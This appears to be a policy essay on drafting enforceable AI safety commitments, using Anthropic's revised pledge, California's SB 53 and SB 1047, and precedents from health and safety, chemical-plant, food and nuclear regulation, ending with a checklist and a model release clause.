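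People relied on the old pledge. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from this impression and broke its promises, even though it had always reserved the right to revise them. Thomas partly agrees, writing that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgment.

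The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to break the pledge. Both object that Anthropic asked for trust based on commitments it could withdraw.

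That complaint applies to firm wording too. The pledge was about as firm as a company's promise can be, yet Anthropic could still remove it with its board's approval. The only real penalty was public anger. Firmer wording would have made the change easier to notice but could not have prevented it.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, in Karpf's view, was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) therefore asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

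A middle position leaves the decision with the developer but requires it to give reasons that an independent party can examine. This avoids fixing a test years in advance and makes an absurd conclusion harder to hide. Courts already review agency decisions this way. Anthropic goes further in principle, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for the industry if third parties decided whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

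Anthropic's present practice falls short of that. The company publishes the reasoning behind its decisions and has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access". But GovAI notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact, and will in effect be "grading its own homework". One of those goals was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as outsiders who are offered rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That suggests public goals can produce useful work without a penalty for missing them, although Anthropic chose the goal, expected to reach it, and judged the result.

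Review also has drawbacks. A company that expects hostile readers may explain its reasons guardedly, and a reviewer who depends on the company for access may soften criticism. Even a frank reviewer can usually only publish an objection. Amodei has suggested that Congress could give a federal body the power to determine when a pause is warranted. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, and a developer's belief about its own safeguards would no longer decide whether it must pause.

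## Drafting choices that keep a commitment open to challenge

Unless legislators take the release decision away from developers, the strength of a safety promise depends on whoever drafts it. That may be the company's own lawyer, a large customer negotiating a contract, or an official deciding how much to demand. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* counts the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. Any of these drafters might start from a sentence like this:

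> We will release a model only if we determine that its safeguards are adequate.

Ten drafting changes would make the commitment easier to challenge, and each has a drawback. Regulators of factories, refineries, reactors and food have tried several of them, with mixed results.

### Make the test objective

Deleting "we determine that" is the obvious start, but a court would then have to work out what "adequate" means. A drafter should replace that word too:

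> We will release a model only if fewer than 5 per cent of attacks get past its safeguards.

The company could break this promise even after careful work, so its lawyers will ask for a looser number or for the words "we reasonably believe". Either can be a fair compromise if the rest of the clause is firm.

Even when a commitment sets a measurable threshold, a passive verb often makes it depend on someone's belief without saying whose. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template for developers, sets one threshold at a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Yet its summary lets a developer proceed once the risk is "deemed acceptable", without naming who decides. When METR revised the template in November 2025, it warned that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels.

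A drafter can also set an objective standard for the developer's conduct. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts required "reasonable assurance", which the bill's author softened in August 2024 after industry objections. Under the final text, a court would have considered several factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

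Reasonable care covers more than a reasonable belief does. A developer might reasonably believe that its filter works and then carelessly launch the model with the filter switched off. It would have kept a promise about its belief but failed to take reasonable care. SB 1047 also put the standard in the statute, so no developer could have weakened it by rewriting a framework. A company that wanted to adopt the same standard voluntarily could write:

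> Whatever else this framework permits, we will take reasonable care to avoid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what reasonable care requires until courts have decided some cases. Governor Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected to a solution not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, though he agreed that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable".

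### Name the evidence

"Fewer than 5 per cent of attacks" leaves open who attacks, how often, and which version of the model they attack. A drafter can settle this in two sentences:

> Testers who did not build the safeguards will make at least 200 attacks on the version we intend to release. The model passes if no more than four succeed.

The limit is four because, if the true success rate were 5 per cent, a test of 200 attacks would produce four or fewer successes only about 2.6 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower. With a limit of five, a safeguard with a 5 per cent rate would pass about 6 per cent of the time.

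Good safeguards can also fail a small test. One that lets through 2 per cent of attacks on average would fail this test more than a third of the time. With 1,000 attacks and a limit of 38 successes, it would almost never fail, but the testing would cost more. The drafter should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, as the EU's code of practice asks signatories to do for their criteria for acceptable risk.

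For dangers that are harder to quantify, *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes replacing phrases such as "significant uplift" with lists of things a model can visibly do. A model would reach the third of four autonomy levels if, for example, a research team using it outpaced unassisted teams by more than two to one. Ayobami would also count any unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence. This stops a company from avoiding its commitment because a task isn't on the list, though someone still has to judge which tasks are equal.

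A list of evidence that a company must consider fails most often when the company considers only what is listed and ignores everything else it knows. The clause should therefore also require decision-makers to consider "any other material evidence we hold". It also helps if outsiders can repeat the company's tests. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers describe how far external bodies could reproduce their assessments, but the enacted law omitted this requirement.

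### Require written reasons before the decision

> Before release, the chief executive will sign a dated statement containing the evidence for release, the strongest evidence against it, and a reply to each written objection from staff. We will not later defend the decision on other grounds.

The last sentence applies the *Chenery* rule to the company, so the company could not defend the release with a study commissioned after an accident. An executive who has to respond to an objection in writing may also realize that she can't answer it.

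Lawyers will worry, with some justification, that a frank statement gives a plaintiff evidence. They may respond by turning it into standard language that lists every risk without weighing any of them. The requirement to answer named objections is the best protection against this, because standard language will not answer a complaint about a specific filter.

A duty to give reasons also needs a trigger that the developer does not control. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required a developer to publish its reasoning, its decision process and the limits of its assessments, but only "if the deployment would pose a catastrophic risk". A developer that concluded there was no such risk would not have had to publish any of this. Requiring reasons for every release above a measured threshold is safer.

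### Put the burden of proof on the developer

British employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have long read this as requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

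According to WLR Daily's *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the prosecution must still prove that the work created a risk of injury, but it need not identify a specific breach. The employer must then show that it did enough.

An MP asked the government to reverse this rule within months of its enactment. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants will "already have considered" which precautions are practicable, as the law requires, according to Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament. In *R v Davies* (2002), a case about a subcontractor killed by a reversing digger, the Court of Appeal added that the relevant facts are within the employer's knowledge and that, in complicated cases, the employer may have the only relevant expertise.

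A nursing home company challenged the rule again after a resident died of burns from scalding bath water. Its lawyers argued that inspectors now had ample powers to investigate, that both sides routinely called experts, and that a jury could convict while still in doubt. In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had already approved the reasoning in *Davies*.

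The arguments for section 40 apply well to AI developers. A developer chose to enter a dangerous business for profit and holds nearly all the evidence. SB 53 imposes civil penalties, so the objection that someone could be convicted despite doubt would carry less weight. But the science of testing AI is young, so a developer might be unable to prove that a safe model was safe. Section 40 partly avoids that problem because the employer has to prove only that it could not reasonably have done more.

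A legislature can move the burden of proof with one sentence. A company can't reliably do this in its own framework, because the law normally decides who must prove what in court. It can get close by promising to have the proof:

> We will not release a model unless our release file demonstrates that its safeguards meet the test. If the evidence is inconclusive, we will not release it.

The Attorney General would still have to prove a violation, but could do so by producing the file and pointing to the gap. METR's template has a limited version of the same idea. If a model performs about as well on biology tests as certain 2025 models that their developers treated as possibly dangerous, it is presumed dangerous too, unless later evidence indicates otherwise.

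A promise to release a model only when a written file demonstrates its safety will delay some safe models. A company may also pad the file and declare that it demonstrates safety, so this promise works best alongside a fixed pass mark or an outside reviewer.

### Tie adequacy to an outside standard

Since 1992, American plants that handle dangerous chemicals have had to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". Under this wording, the profession's view counts as well as the company's. The rule does not list the practices. In *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, Galassi (2016) told inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that employers choose which ones to apply.

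Under the same memo, if an employer departs from a "shall" provision in the code it has adopted, OSHA presumes a violation and the employer has to explain itself. Departing from a "should" provision creates no such presumption. An employer that meets the published code but breaks its own stricter rules may also face a citation.

A dispute over a BP refinery in Ohio shows how an outside standard can fail. Pressure-relief valves stop a vessel from bursting, but if too much pressure is lost in the pipe leading to a valve, the valve can open and close rapidly until it breaks. OSHA alleged that losses above 3 per cent violated good engineering practice. The American Petroleum Institute's standard recommended a limit of 3 per cent but added that "an engineering analysis" might permit more. BP relied on that exception to allow losses of up to 7 per cent in some existing installations.

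OSHRC, the federal commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, ruled for BP on this point in 2018. OSHA argued that nobody could use the exception because the institute had never explained how to do the analysis. The commission answered that the standard required no particular method. OSHA had proposed penalties of $2,870,000 for 65 alleged violations. In the end, two of the 56 alleged violations still in dispute survived, with a single $7,000 penalty.

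One of BP's lawyers, Christopher Bacon, told EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* that there can be several good practices as long as a company shows "a deliberative process" behind its choice. An AI developer could make the same argument, so a drafter should close off the exceptions:

> Our safeguards will meet [standard, edition], including every provision it recommends. Where the standard allows alternatives, we will choose one and publish our choice before testing begins.

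There are few standards for AI safeguards yet that a commitment could cite, and companies with a stake in the outcome will help write any that emerge. In the meantime, an outside body could write the attacks used to test the safeguards and leave the developer to run them, which requires far less agreement than a full standard. Bank regulation offers a precedent. Before the 2008 crisis, Ayobami explains, American banks designed the hypothetical recessions against which they tested themselves. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set the scenarios and banks ran them through their own models.

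### Give an independent body the decision

A strict standard can achieve little when the company applies it alone, as American food law shows. A substance added to food does not need approval if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. On paper, this standard is stronger than "we reasonably believe" because it depends on what experts think. But according to HHS, the US health department, manufacturers have been able to decide for themselves since 1958 that a substance meets the standard, without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

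Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) describes who made 451 safety decisions on food additives between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22 per cent, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13 per cent, and panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made 64 per cent. Of the 290 panels, 225 included at least one of the same ten people. An AI developer that promised to consult "independent experts" could easily end up with a similar arrangement.

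The exemption sensibly spares the FDA from reviewing substances such as vinegar, but it has also covered some that turned out to be dangerous. GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, noted that regulators had later banned a few of them. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the FDA had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

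In August 2026 the FDA proposed requiring manufacturers to notify it of their conclusions. Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* stresses that companies would still decide first, because the proposal requires notice, not approval. But the FDA would know which decisions to examine.

Nuclear regulation uses equally vague wording, but a regulator decides whether the standard has been met. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may license a reactor to operate only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the operator can run it without endangering the public. The commission has refused to equate the phrase with any fixed level of confidence, such as 95 per cent. But the applicant has to convince the commission, which employs its own engineers and has detailed technical rules. If an AI company copied "reasonable assurance" into its framework, it would still not have to convince a regulator.

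The timing of an independent decision matters too. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), unions objected to a permit to build a reactor near Detroit before the safety questions had been settled. They feared that once the company had spent its money, officials would feel obliged to let it operate. The Supreme Court allowed the permit because the agency would still have to make a full safety finding before operation. A developer that has just spent a fortune training a model puts its evaluator under the same pressure, so the evaluator's right to refuse should be in writing before training starts:

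> We will not release the model unless [evaluator] confirms in writing that it passed. We will pay the evaluator the same whatever the result, and may replace the evaluator only if [independent trust] consents.

Under METR's template, before a developer uses a model that can automate much of AI research, a governance board and a third-party organisation should both approve the argument that it is safe. Elsewhere in the template, outside assessment only "may inform decisions".

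An evaluator with a veto can delay a good product or make a mistake, and few organisations are qualified to do the job. But Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without any outside check, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Companies will more readily accept an auditor than an evaluator with a veto, and six agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, but an auditor usually reports on a decision and cannot stop it.

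### Add duties that do not depend on belief

A company that keeps the final judgment for itself can still promise to do certain things at set times, and a challenger can check those promises against dates and logs. METR's November template requires a light round of tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before the model receives new tools. It also requires a full assessment at least every six months for the most capable models on sale.

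Exceptions can undo these choices. The template's six-month assessment lapses if the model is "considered similarly safe or safer" than another, so the developer's opinion again determines whether an assessment is required. A better exception would depend on something outsiders can see, such as whether the developer has withdrawn the model from sale.

Rigid dates can also push staff into hurried testing, as Anthropic found with its early three-month rule. A short period of grace deals with most of that problem, provided the company has to admit that it used it:

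> We will repeat the test every six months. If we are more than 14 days late, we will publish the reason and will not release the new model features to any more users until we finish the test.

### Say who interprets the text

If a framework is silent about interpretation, the company will interpret it first and may act on its reading long before a court sees the dispute. A drafter can set a default:

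> If a provision has two reasonable meanings, the more protective one applies. We may publish a clarification, which will apply only to models whose testing begins after it is published.

A rule that ambiguous clauses take their more protective reading would probably have decided the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own clause ambiguous and relied on the reading that required less of it. The drawback is that the more protective reading of a badly written sentence may occasionally require pointless work that nobody intended. The company can prevent that by clarifying the sentence early.

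Drafters should also decide which clause takes priority when two overlap. Part of the BP case concerned valves that the company admitted were deficient. One provision required BP to document that equipment met good practice, while another let it keep running faulty equipment if it took interim precautions. OSHA thought BP had to comply with both. OSHRC found the documentation rule ambiguous and rejected OSHA's reading as unreasonable. A sentence giving one provision priority could have prevented the dispute. Safety frameworks often contain similar overlaps, such as a firm release condition in one chapter and a general power to accept remaining risks in another.

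### Bar changes after a threshold is crossed

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new text. A framework can close that gap voluntarily:

> A change that weakens a requirement takes effect 30 days after we publish it. It does not apply to any model that had reached the threshold, or had begun testing, before publication.

The company can still improve its policy and can always make it stricter, but it can't fail a test and relax the pass mark the next day. METR's template includes a changelog, which helps outsiders notice a change but does not stop it from applying immediately.

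A frozen rule may be a bad one. If its test turns out to measure nothing useful, the company would have to hold back a model for no reason. Letting an outside trust approve urgent changes is safer than letting the company declare an emergency itself. The drafter should also freeze the test methods and definitions, because a company that cannot edit its framework may still be able to edit the technical annex the framework cites.

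### Name an enforcer and a remedy

The proposed food rule has a weakness at this stage too. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), the FDA would treat a manufacturer's failure to notify it as one factor in deciding which substances to review. The consumer group CSPI (2026) complained that the proposal lacks clear enforcement mechanisms. A manufacturer with a doubtful ingredient might reasonably prefer not to notify the FDA and hope the agency never reviews the ingredient.

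SB 1047 would have allowed larger penalties than SB 53, which caps them at $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047's penalties could have reached 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

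A company cannot give itself a regulator, but it can place the promise where an existing one can enforce it, by stating that the clause is part of its framework under SB 53. It can also sign a contract with an independent trust that lets the trust go to court. The trust would have standing without having to show that it had lost money, provided the contract is binding and clearly gives it that right:

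> [Trust] may obtain a court order to enforce this clause. If we release a model in breach of it, we will suspend public access within 48 hours and restore it only after the model passes the test.

A court order is more useful than compensation because the trust would have little financial loss to claim for. The developer takes the risk that the trust will act unreasonably or use the threat of a lawsuit as leverage. An order does little once the developer has published a model's weights, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded. For those models, the trust would need the power to act before release.

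### One release under five clauses

In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a filter meant to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Company testers defeat the filter in 4 of 200 attempts (2 per cent), and outside testers defeat it in 30 of 200 (15 per cent). The head of safety objects to the release in writing. The chief executive reads both reports and the objection, then approves the release without recording a reply.

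Luck does not explain the gap between the two results. If both groups had been equally good at defeating the filter, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 trials. The outside testers must have used better attacks or had some other advantage. Whether the release broke a promise depends on how the developer phrased it:

| The clause | Breached? | What a challenger must prove |
|---|---|---|
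| "We may delay release if we consider the filter too weak" | No | That some law outside the text limits the company's choice |
| "We will release only if we determine that fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeed" | Probably not | That the chief executive never reached this conclusion or did not believe it |
| "We will release only if we reasonably believe that fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeed" | Probably | That no reasonable developer with both reports could have believed it |
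| "We will release only if fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeed" | Probably | Which attacks count, and how often they succeed |
| "We will release only if no more than 4 of 200 attacks by the outside testers succeed" | Yes | What the outside testers reported |

Under the "determine" clause, the head of safety's objection proves that the chief executive knew of a serious doubt, but not that she shared it. She can say that she trusted her own team's result, which on its own is fairly good evidence of a rate below 5 per cent. A challenger would need more evidence, such as a message in which she admits that the filter leaks. If her approval recorded only that the benefits justified the risks, the challenger could argue instead that she never made the required determination.

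Adding "reasonably" makes it much harder for the developer to dismiss the outside report. The developer's best answer is that the outside testers had help that real attackers would lack, such as a copy of the filter's code. If that is true and the file records it, the belief may have been reasonable. If the experts are evenly divided on the point, the challenger loses. If the developer had instead promised to hold a file demonstrating the filter's strength, the same divided evidence would count against the developer.

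The plain factual clause is stricter than the reasonable-belief clause but may take longer to litigate, because "attacks" could mean attacks by amateurs, by experts or by whoever attacks after the release, and the true rate may differ for each. But a challenger can use evidence from after the release.

Only the last clause makes the result obvious, because it names the testers. If it had referred to "testing", the developer could have chosen the 2 per cent result or diluted the bad one with more tests of its own. The two tests together give 34 successes in 400 attempts, or 8.5 per cent, which is over the limit. But if company testers made another 1,000 attempts and again succeeded 2 per cent of the time, the combined rate would fall to about 3.9 per cent, even though the filter had not improved.

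None of the five clauses makes failing to reply to the head of safety a breach in itself. A duty to answer written objections would, and a challenger could prove that breach from the release file without knowing any biology or statistics.

### A checklist and a model clause

Before accepting a draft, a reader can ask:

- Could a stranger with the release file tell whether the company kept the promise?
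- Did someone fix the pass mark, the testers and the version of the model before any results came in?
- Does unclear evidence stop the release or allow it?
- Who outside the company can refuse, and who can replace them?
- Which text applies if the company changes the framework halfway through?
- Who can go to court, and what can they ask for?

A company is unlikely to accept every change at once. The outside test with a fixed pass mark is the most important to keep, followed by the dated reasons, because together they let a challenger prove a breach mostly from two documents. A veto is more powerful, but its value depends on the body that holds it.

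The clause below combines the ten changes. The numbers are illustrative, and a drafter would need a statistician and a specialist in the relevant danger to set real ones.

> **Release of models above the biological threshold**
>
> 1. We will not release a model above this threshold unless it passes the test in paragraph 2 and [evaluator] confirms this in writing.
> 2. The evaluator will attack the version we intend to release at least 200 times, using the methods in the published annex. The model passes if no more than four attacks succeed. We will not combine the result with other tests, and only the evaluator may order a repeat.
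> 3. Even if the model passes, we will not release it if other evidence we hold would lead a reasonable external safety researcher to conclude that 5 per cent or more of attacks would succeed. If the evidence is inconclusive, we will not release the model.
> 4. Before release, the chief executive will sign a dated statement of the evidence on both sides, with a reply to each written objection from staff. We will not later defend the decision on other grounds.
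> 5. On the day of release we will publish the result, the number of attacks and the evaluator's name. We will repeat the test every six months while the model is available, and suspend public access within 48 hours if it fails.
> 6. Our safeguards will also meet [standard, edition], including every provision it recommends.
> 7. Where this clause has two reasonable meanings, the more protective one applies. This clause prevails over any general power in this framework to accept risk.
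> 8. A change that weakens this clause or its annex takes effect 30 days after we publish it, and does not apply to a model that had already reached the threshold or begun testing.
> 9. This clause is part of our framework under SB 53. [Trust] may also enforce it by court order under its contract with us. If we release a model in breach of it, we will suspend public access within 48 hours until the model complies.
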